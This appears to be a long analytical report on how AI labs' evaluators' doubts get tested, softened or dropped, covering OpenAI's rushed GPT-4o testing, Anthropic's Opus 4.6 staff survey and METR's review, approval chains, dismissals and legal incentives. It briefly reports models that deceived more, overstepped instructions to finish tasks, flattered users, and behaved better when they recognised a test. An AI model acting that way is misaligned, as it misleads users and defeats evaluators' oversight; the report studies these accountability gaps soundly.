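An evaluator can try to test a hunch. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, was alarmed that people were trusting its technology when they were emotionally vulnerable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that she asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In the debate that followed, she could show colleagues what the model had written.

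A few bad replies are enough to start an argument, but to set a pass mark, someone has to define the behaviour, write prompts that bring it out, check that the grader agrees with human judges, and run the test on older models for comparison. OpenAI described emotional reliance as "challenging to measure" in August 2025 and published an evaluation of it in October. Evaluators often have much less time than that.

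OpenAI spent one week testing the original GPT-4o, released in May 2024, for catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet the launch date, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

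A representative of the testing team replied that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the schedule had been "squeezed". The team had held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities in advance. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. About three months after the launch, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) that it evaluates new models "thoroughly". This gave readers little reason to suspect that its own staff had complained about the schedule.

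The fallback was a sensible precaution against a failed test, but it would have been less useful to an evaluator who started to worry on the fifth day about something the tests didn't cover. She would have had two days to build a new test, and without one she would have had nothing that clearly counted as alarming.

In April 2025, two weeks before the HH launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's test periods had become much shorter. Eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing. One current tester called the new approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and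 tests on near-final models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

Automation mostly speeds up tests that already exist. If software can run in an afternoon what used to take a team a month, a shorter schedule need not mean less of this testing. But The Decoder notes that specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, require custom datasets and fine-tuning (further training of the model). An evaluator with a new worry may also struggle to find colleagues who can help. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

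A lab can build new tests late if it is willing to wait. OpenAI built two of its alignment evaluations for Astra after the model finished training. Even then, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had only three days with Astra. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but the model often showed signs of knowing it was being tested. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, and OpenAI included that opinion in the system card.

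More time would have helped the April 2025 update only if someone had used it to find out what was bothering the testers. Another month of A/B tests might just have produced more satisfied users.

### How much weight a hunch deserves

The case for launching HH was reasonable. Hunches are often wrong, someone will dislike almost any new version, and a company that stopped for every objection would release almost nothing. The testers were also few and judged partly by taste. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less, some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. A tester with the same reaction would have reported that the safer model felt off.

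Even a well-founded hunch can be wrong about the cause. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a more humanlike voice, and some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. This led the company to study users' emotional attachment with researchers at MIT. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most fared worst. If OpenAI had acted on the hunch and removed the voice, it would have given up a popular feature without solving the problem.

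A chatbot update is also easy to reverse, so a company can argue for releasing it and watching for trouble. This is a decent argument for small changes in style. It is weaker for a product with about 500 million weekly users, some of whom may act on bad advice before the rollback. It fails for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because that person keeps what they learned even after the company withdraws the model.

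The HH case can't settle how often testers are right, because post-mortems favour the doubts that proved right. To judge hunches in general, a lab would have to count the false alarms too, as well as the faults that no tester noticed. Here is an invented record of 100 updates that had all passed their tests:

| | Serious fault | No serious fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers had a hunch | 8 | 18 | 26 |
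| Testers had no hunch | 2 | 72 | 74 |

These testers are wrong in 18 cases out of 26, and a manager might well get tired of them. But an update they worry about has a 31% chance of a serious fault, compared with 3% for the rest. If the company delayed all 26, it would delay a little over three updates for each faulty one. That is worthwhile if a faulty launch is more than about three times as bad as a delay, provided the delay is long enough to find the fault. If investigators find only half of the faults, a faulty launch has to be more than six times as bad.

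Suppose the testers had worried about only 2 of the 10 faulty updates and the same 18 sound ones. An update they worried about would then have a 10% chance of a serious fault, the same as an update picked at random, so the company should ignore their worries. Yet these testers could also point to two post-mortems where they had been right.

To tell the two groups apart, a lab would have to ask testers for their view before every launch, including launches that don't worry them. The testers would need to write down what they expect to go wrong, ideally with a probability. Otherwise a complaint about "tone" could be counted as correct whatever the fault turned out to be. The lab would also have to keep testing any version it held back, because without those tests a hunch that stopped a launch could never be proved wrong.

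At five major updates a year, a lab would need 20 years to build a record of 100 launches. It could do so much sooner by asking testers about every version that reaches an A/B test, not just the one it releases. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't report how often its testers had been right or wrong before, and the only evidence it offers for valuing vibe checks more highly is the HH launch itself.

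## How a staff survey turned mixed answers into "none"

Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and the survey became its main evidence that the model could not yet do a junior AI researcher's job. Five of the 16 respondents initially indicated that the model already could, or probably would be able to within three months. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the number at zero. Outsiders know about the change because Anthropic published the original answers in its system card and later showed the questionnaire to an external reviewer.

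### Why Anthropic asked its staff

The survey concerned a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses it if it could take over the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 stresses that a model can do most of such a researcher's short tasks without crossing the threshold, because the job also requires competence over long projects.

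Anthropic used to rely mainly on automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It scored 0.61 on a suite of small research projects, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled it out. In another test, it had to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work) but only 190-fold with the standard one, so the standard scaffold evidently didn't bring out everything the model could do.

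Since the tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic based its decision "primarily" on the staff survey. It also had some evidence from daily work, including many real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reacted to the use of a survey with "Yikes" in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), but agreed with the decision on safeguards and thought other labs' systems were worse.

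The survey had a limited effect on what Anthropic had to do. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed strong security against theft, which the model already had, and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic wrote such an argument anyway, in its report on sabotage, because it was unsure that the model fell below the threshold. But ruling out the threshold did allow a shorter risk report. In that report, Anthropic spends five pages on automated research, argues almost entirely from the model's limits, and says it would need to write a more comprehensive report if it became less confident in those limits.

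### From 16 answers to zero

Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely and three said it was likely. The other two thought the model could already replace such a researcher with the tools it had.

Anthropic then contacted the last five directly. This was reasonable, because several had given other answers that didn't fit. For example, some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said it had hardly sped up their own work. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It counted all five as not believing the model met the threshold.

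The result lost detail as it moved from the survey section to the summaries:

| Where the result appears | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| System card, survey section | 11 said unlikely, 3 likely and 2 already possible; Anthropic contacted the last five, who clarified or changed their views |
| System card, summary of the autonomy tests | 0 of 16 believed the model could become a replacement within three months |
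| System card, account of the release decision | None of the 16 believed it, though "some" thought powerful enough scaffolding would be sufficient |
| Risk report | None of the participants believed the model met the threshold |

Anthropic disclosed the five answers in the card. They were already in an earlier edition, so the company didn't add them in response to criticism. But someone who reads only the risk report can't tell that anyone first answered differently.

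Anthropic's own doubts also became harder to see, because the overview of its risk report is much more reassuring than its system card. In the card, Anthropic called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said the margin to the threshold was unclear. In the overview, it wrote that the model was "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields. These statements don't strictly conflict, since automating a whole field is harder than replacing one junior employee. Later in the report, Anthropic also acknowledges that even the junior job had become harder to rule out.

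In a smaller example, Anthropic wrote in the risk report that staff estimates of how much the model raised their productivity, with a median of 100%, were "more modest" than in earlier surveys of heavy users. Yet Anthropic had reported the same median for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The average had fallen from 220% to 152%, but the risk report includes neither figure.

### The answer that was missing

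METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic gave it the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five people never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but the answer would then be unusable, not a "no". METR proposed saying that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

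METR called the miscount a significant issue, meaning that it added real uncertainty but did not change the report's main conclusion. METR also noticed that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, while the risk report left out the word "modest". The omission slightly overstated the result, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think that large ones would be.

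Both criticisms appear in METR's original review, which covers the text as it stood on 27 April 2026. METR also wrote an updated review, which leaves the criticisms out of its main findings because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR recommended that readers use the original. In the updated summary, METR wrote that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and only a footnote explains that this assumes a correction.

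### What "under 50%" covers

METR's more basic objection was that the survey question's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%.

Suppose that eleven staff put the chance at 5% and five put it at 40%. All 16 are below 50%, so the company can truthfully report that none of them thinks the model will probably become a replacement. But their average estimate is

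(11 × 5% + 5 × 40%) ÷ 16 ≈ 16%

or about the chance of rolling a six. A lab that saw a one-in-six chance of crossing a threshold within three months would have good reason to start preparing stronger safeguards. "None of the participants" suggests that there is nothing to prepare for. The result would also be "none" if all 16 staff had said 1%, or if all 16 had said 49%.

The 16% in this example isn't the chance of a catastrophe, because a model could do a junior researcher's job without harming anyone. But Anthropic used the survey to support its rating of "very low" risk. METR pointed out that, from this question alone, the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and rated this a significant issue too. A careful reader of the risk report could have worked out part of the problem, since Anthropic mentions the 50% cut-off when it describes the question, though not when it gives the result.

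METR was also sceptical that staff could estimate the chance accurately, however many options they had. It had come to doubt survey answers about AI's effect on people's work after its own experiments on software developers' productivity with AI. It was especially doubtful that staff could judge what a model might do with much better scaffolding if they hadn't spent much time with it. The code test supports this concern, since a participant who had seen only the 190-fold speedup would probably not have guessed that another scaffold could more than double it.

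The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safeguard level at stake, and told staff in the opening that it was a main input into ruling that level "out or in". The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought mentioning the survey's purpose was acceptable, but suspected that the title and opening made reassuring answers somewhat more likely. It also thought the table's heading could lead staff to understate what the model could do. It rated both problems as minor.

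### Following up only the worried

METR noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than in a survey. This fits the research on employees who soften bad news for their superiors. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and it rated the issue as minor.

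Selective follow-up can distort a count even when nobody feels any pressure. Suppose that 16 people answer a survey in a hurry and three of them misread the question. Two say yes but would say no after thinking about it, and one says no but would say yes:

| | Would say yes on reflection | Would say no on reflection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First said yes | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| First said no | 1 | 10 | 11 |
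| Total | 4 | 12 | 16 |

If the company talks to all 16 respondents, it ends up with four yeses. If it talks only to the five who said yes, it corrects the two answers that overstated the model's abilities but not the one that understated them, and ends up with three. Talking only to people who said yes can lower the count but can't raise it.

Anthropic's choice to follow up only with the people who said yes can reasonably be defended. Doctors often retest only the patients who test positive, which works well if the original test rarely misses anyone who is ill. AI R&D-4 is so demanding that people who misunderstand it will probably imagine something easier and say yes by mistake. If hardly anyone says no by mistake, talking only to the people who said yes would find most of the errors.

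But Anthropic set aside all five of the worrying answers, which suggests that the question was easy to misread or to answer without much thought. Some of the eleven reassuring answers may have had the same problem. For example, someone could have judged the model with its current tools and forgotten about the three months of improvements. At least one participant estimated a productivity gain of 700%. If that person also answered "unlikely", Anthropic had as much reason to follow up as it did with the inconsistencies it looked into. A mistaken "no" is also the more dangerous error, because it can lead a lab to apply weaker safeguards than it should.

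### What a true 0 of 16 would mean

Even if all 16 people had said no from the start, the sample would have been small. Imagine a large group of similar staff in which a share *p* would say yes. The chance that 16 people picked at random would all say no is (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 17%:

(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

The 95% upper bound is therefore 17%, so a unanimous "no" from 16 people is compatible with about one in six of their colleagues saying yes. With only the 15 usable answers, the bound rises to 18%. Anthropic would have needed about 60 unanimous answers to bring it below 5%. The calculation also assumes random selection, but Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles so that heavy users would not dominate.

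The 17% describes what staff would say, not the chance that the model crosses the threshold. Every employee could say no and be wrong, perhaps because nobody had tried the right scaffold. One in six could also say yes about a model that was far below the threshold. To draw a conclusion about the model from these opinions, a lab needs a rough estimate of how many employees would say yes if the model had crossed the threshold.

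Anthropic had not set a number in advance for Opus 4.6. It expected a model over the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" from staff in most or all parts of the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 had given a more specific rule, under which a survey supported a rule-out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold.

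Opus 4.6 would have passed this older test even with all five worrying answers counted. Five out of 16 is 31%, and a median gain of 100% is a twofold boost. The comparison is rough because the question had changed, but the new question was probably easier to say yes to, since it allowed for three months of improvements. Anthropic could therefore have reported the original split in the risk report, using one more line in a table, and still defended the same conclusion.

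### Right conclusion, weak evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this on its own tests and the model's public track record, not on the survey. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and other internal evidence, which helped but was not enough. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report.

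Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published the system card. The company had to decide in February, before months of public use could show whether the model was automating anyone's research. Later evidence can therefore support the conclusion without showing that the survey was an adequate basis for it. If a future model crosses the threshold, a lab that waits for this kind of evidence will get it only after release.

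METR also found two gaps in the argument that even a perfect survey would not have filled. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. The other gap was that AI could dramatically speed up AI research without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction, staff could truthfully say that no model had replaced a researcher, even though progress might be accelerating dangerously.

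### Earlier and later surveys

Anthropic has changed both the question and the participants since its survey for Opus 4:

| Model | Who took part | What Anthropic asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 researchers | Can it completely automate a junior researcher? | 0 of 4 said yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | The same | 0 of 18 said yes; 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats |
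| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff in more varied roles | Will it probably be a drop-in replacement within three months? | 5 of 16 gave worrying answers at first; Anthropic published 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 participants | Strengths and limitations, including whether it is already a replacement | 1 of 18 said it already was |

The survey for Opus 4 had only four participants, so it showed very little about the rest of the staff. The 95% upper bound on the share who would have answered differently is 53%. But Anthropic didn't need the survey much, because the model was still well below the thresholds on most automated tests. Each participant also spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research before answering.

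Anthropic kept this procedure for Opus 4.5 but recruited mainly from the 30 staff who used its coding tool, Claude Code, the most. The survey section reports that two people called the model a near-complete replacement, but the summary of the autonomy results says only that nobody believed it could fully automate the job. That was accurate, since neither of the two thought the model had crossed the threshold, but it doesn't tell readers that two experienced users thought the model was close.

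For Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved away from surveying heavy users because their work may be unusually easy to automate. It admitted that people who rarely use a model find it hard to judge what it can do. The change also makes the surveys difficult to compare. Two of the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6 thought it could already do the job, compared with one of 18 for the more capable Mythos Preview. The difference could come from who took part, how they understood the question, or chance, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was worse at research.

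Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, as quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, this time reported a single "yes" instead of a zero. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements on 25 March, two weeks before the card came out on 7 April, so the criticism may have had some influence. The person may also have stood by their answer.

Anthropic also reported a fourfold productivity gain for Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked what the company meant by productivity and how far it endorsed the number. On one reading, having the model was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in one. The 2025 rule required a boost below threefold. If the fourfold figure is comparable to the earlier medians, Mythos Preview would have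 failed that rule, even though only one person in 18 thought it could already replace a researcher.

METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording, and either offer an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let staff enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe how much access participants had to the model and for how long. It suggested tracking other signs of faster AI progress, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research. The Mythos Preview survey had 18 participants, hardly more than the one METR criticised, but Anthropic had published it before METR finished its review.

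Anthropic covered automated AI research again in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report. Unless outsiders see the questionnaire or hear from a reviewer who has, they can't tell whether a new "no" from staff means "almost certainly not" or, as with Opus 4.6, anything up to 50%.

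## What managers, lawyers and press staff change

After an evaluator writes her doubt into an internal report, the report goes to managers, lawyers and press staff. Managers have to decide what to do with the model, lawyers look for sentences that could hurt the company in court, and press staff consider how a journalist would quote those sentences. Any of them may have a decent reason to change her wording, and outsiders rarely see the earlier draft.

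### OpenAI's approval chain

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone they designate, can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

Leadership also appoints the group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can decide without the group, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". The board committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

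A doubt could appear in four places along the way:

| Document | Main readers | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Safety Advisory Group | Test results, and observations that affect how to interpret them |
| Safeguards Report | Safety Advisory Group | How well the protections work, the remaining risk, and notable limitations of the information |
| Record of the group's decision | Leadership; the board committee if it asks | The decision and the reasoning |
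| Published findings | Everyone | Scope of testing, results, and reasons for deploying |

The first two have an obvious place for an evaluator's doubt. After that, she depends on other people's discretion, because OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to record or publish a disagreement. Suppose four of the group's seven members think the safeguards are too weak, but the chair sides with the other three and recommends release. The chief executive could receive the same recommendation as if all seven had agreed. A conscientious chair would probably mention the split, and the board committee could ask about it. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't promise them an account of the argument.

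The rule on publication has a similar gap. OpenAI promises to publish test results, its reasoning and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". A doubt that management considered and rejected was not decisive, so an editor could cut it without breaking the rule. The group may also ask independent experts for opinions as part of its evidence, but OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing them.

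This version dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach when it published a separate governance document in May for regulators in California and the EU.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, discloses less about its procedure than OpenAI does. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves approval to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies and names a few internal councils as examples. It doesn't explain who chairs them, who breaks a tie, or whether an executive can bypass them. OpenAI's gaps are easier to criticise partly because it published more of its rules.

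### Who does the preparedness work

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) Engadget apologised for repeating the claim. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two sides mostly disagree about what to call the new arrangement. OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February to run preparedness but no longer does. A month earlier, OpenAI had merged safety and research under a new vice-president role (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

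An evaluator who distrusts a biology test now has an obvious person to tell, and that person may work close to the engineers who can fix the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) supports this arrangement with the fair point that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. But some doubts apply to more than one subject. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results in all three areas are suspect, and none of the three leaders clearly has to deal with the problem. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could take it on, provided one of the three leaders refers it to them.

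### Bad news that got through

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that the company suspected Astra might be "Critical" for cyberattacks, a day after it had concluded that it could not rule this out. The company described its evaluations as preliminary and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The published account kept the uncertainty because management had already adopted it as the official finding and was using it to explain the pause, so nobody had a reason to tone it down.

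Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that in late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Jain said the model had done badly on alignment tests, where it deceived more than its predecessors and was more likely to overstep its instructions to finish a task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for cancelling the release but objected that a private company should not make that decision.

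These two cases are evidence against the cynical view that managers suppress anything that might delay a product. But in both, the test results clearly supported caution, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an evaluator has a less measurable worry about a model with good scores.

David Robinson was unusually well placed to see what happens to such worries. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

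A safety staffer who quit OpenAI complained mainly about haste. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. He blamed the culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

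Reviewers in a hurry can remove a doubt without wanting to hide it, because cutting a puzzling sentence is quicker than asking the evaluator what she meant. If Robinson is right about the pace, a rule against censorship would do little to keep such sentences in, but an extra week might help.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 2 October the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. The three disputed this in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they addressed to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, among others. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni wrote that their contacts with outside organisations had been part of their jobs. Jasmine Wang wrote that she had opened an executive's email by accident, through access she had already asked IT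 staff to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, argued that the company should say what kind of information was involved, because that determines whether dismissal was justified.

The letter also gives mixed evidence about internal dissent. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the week of the dismissals, staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their former employer, so this counts against the idea that OpenAI had long been suppressing such arguments. But they also believed that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid. This is an impression, and they have an interest in it, but it is plausible because an employee who can't tell which conduct led to three colleagues'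 dismissals will probably be more careful about what she writes and who receives it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

In November OpenAI began placing assessors from four outside organisations inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The three people who were dismissed had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop such plans.

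### Edited research at Google, OpenAI and Meta

The best-documented allegations of editing concern research papers and internal studies. They do not involve system cards or risk reports.

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as categorising people by race or political affiliation. Reuters relied on internal messages and interviews with researchers. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. Google declined to comment.

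Reuters could also compare drafts with published text. One draft on recommendation systems raised concerns that they could promote disinformation and unfair results. The final paper instead said they could promote accurate information and fairness. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the final version would have had no reason to think a warning had been removed.

The OpenAI allegations rest more on people's accounts of the company's motives. In December 2025 Wired reported claims by four people close to the matter that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. One economist wrote in a parting message that the team faced growing pressure to advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope. Both accounts could be accurate, because a team can publish more papers while avoiding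 unwelcome ones. Fortune (2024) had earlier reported a complaint about the influence of the "lobbying wings of OpenAI" on what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

Lawyers played a larger part in the Meta case. In September 2025, two former researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had screened and altered internal research on risks to children in virtual reality. Meta said the allegations relied on selected documents that gave a false picture, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. The number of studies is evidence against a ban on such research, but one would need the drafts to check whether lawyers changed the findings.

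These cases show that large technology companies have sometimes given legal and communications staff a say over unwelcome findings, and they show what kinds of changes result. They don't show how often this happens with risk assessments. A company can usually abandon a research paper without anyone noticing, but people expect a system card with a major launch, so pressure is more likely to change the card's wording than to stop its publication. Google's 2020 reviewers were also handling academic papers, and no evidence connects them to the lab's later tests for dangerous capabilities. The Meta allegations are probably the closest comparison, because an internal study of harm to users raises similar legal concerns to a risk report.

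### Why a lawyer might want less in writing

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Investigators can demand them too. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, made demands of both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. An evaluator's message that "this test probably misses the ability we care about" could reach a court years later, after someone has used that ability to cause harm. A jury would read it as a warning that the company ignored, even if she meant it as one consideration among twenty.

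A cautious lawyer might advise staff to write less, to use milder words, or to send sensitive findings through the legal department. According to the Washington Post, the documents that researchers gave Congress in the Meta case included suggestions of the last two kinds. Sending findings to lawyers offers less protection than it seems to, because US law protects confidential requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts, such as a failed test. A company that expects a lawsuit must also keep its relevant records.

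Writing less can cost a company more than it saves, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing harm that would cost its maker $1 billion, or $1.2 billion if a plaintiff finds a written warning. Suppose also that in a quarter of cases, a written warning leads someone to fix the problem before it causes harm. The expected cost of the harm is then $20 million without a written warning and at most $18 million with one.

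No written warning: 2% × $1 billion = $20 million

Written warning: 1.5% × $1.2 billion = $18 million

The company saves $2 million by letting the evaluator write the warning. The break-even point is one fix for every six warnings. Below that rate, silence costs the company less, but it is still worse for the people the model would harm. A legal department sees the extra $200 million whenever it occurs, but it doesn't see the lawsuits that a warning prevented.

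The law also gives companies a reason to disclose doubts. A company that tells the public a model is safe while hiding what it knows about a serious danger may be liable for deceiving consumers or investors. This matters more to a company that is about to sell shares, as The Next Web reports OpenAI is preparing to do. A written doubt then becomes evidence that the company knew about the danger. Publishing the doubt removes much of the legal risk, but so does never writing it down, which is less embarrassing for the company when the model launches.

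Even then, the law doesn't clearly favour an evaluator who is in the minority. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a company's honest opinion can mislead investors in a share offering if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. But the court also gave the example of a company that says it believes a practice is legal, without mentioning that one junior lawyer had doubts while six senior colleagues approved. It said the omission would not make the statement misleading, even if the junior lawyer later proved right.

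A rule-out is also largely an opinion. If courts treated it the same way, a lab could probably leave out one evaluator's objection as long as her senior colleagues had honestly considered and rejected it. It would be much riskier to leave out that the lab had never run an important test, or that most of its experts disagreed. The threat of investor lawsuits therefore pushes companies to disclose the largest gaps in their evidence but gives them little reason to disclose ordinary dissent. Lawyers also have a reason to replace a specific doubt with a general caveat about the limits of testing, because the caveat may seem to offer some protection.

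### Cards that arrive after the model

A company can also publish every doubt, but too late for anyone to act on it before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card, its name for a system card, by 9 April. A spokesperson had been saying since 2 April that one was "forthcoming". Google published a card later that month.

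Google had signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and at later government summits. The White House commitments called for reports covering safety evaluations and significant limitations for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The 2024 Seoul commitments let signatories withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Because that exception covers what a company publishes, it is hard to see how it would justify publishing nothing for weeks.

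The Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before releasing it. If so, its evaluators already had results, and probably some doubts, on launch day. The public had no written account of the testing. Google also didn't answer when the reporters asked whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government's testers, so readers could not turn to an outside opinion in the meantime.

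OpenAI had also been late earlier that year, publishing the system card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after first releasing the tool. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, attributed such delays to companies "releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush".

A card published after launch may be more accurate, since staff have had more time to write it and can include problems that users found. But the delay also changes how an editor sees doubts. Before launch, "we are not sure that the filter will stop a determined user" is a reason to delay. After three weeks without a known disaster, the same sentence can seem out of date, and an editor may cut it in good faith. Those three weeks are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, though. A model with a 1% chance per month of contributing to a catastrophe would have a more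 than 99% chance of not doing so in its first three weeks.

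## What regulators are told

Regulators can get documents that the public never sees, so a doubt that an editor cut from a system card might still reach an official. But a lab has little reason to send more than the rules require. A European code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois cover the most capable models, or soon will. The European code requires far more detail about how a lab tested its model than the state laws do. None of the four explicitly requires a lab to report that its staff disagreed with a finding.

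### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies to only a few companies, according to the Commission's web page on the code.

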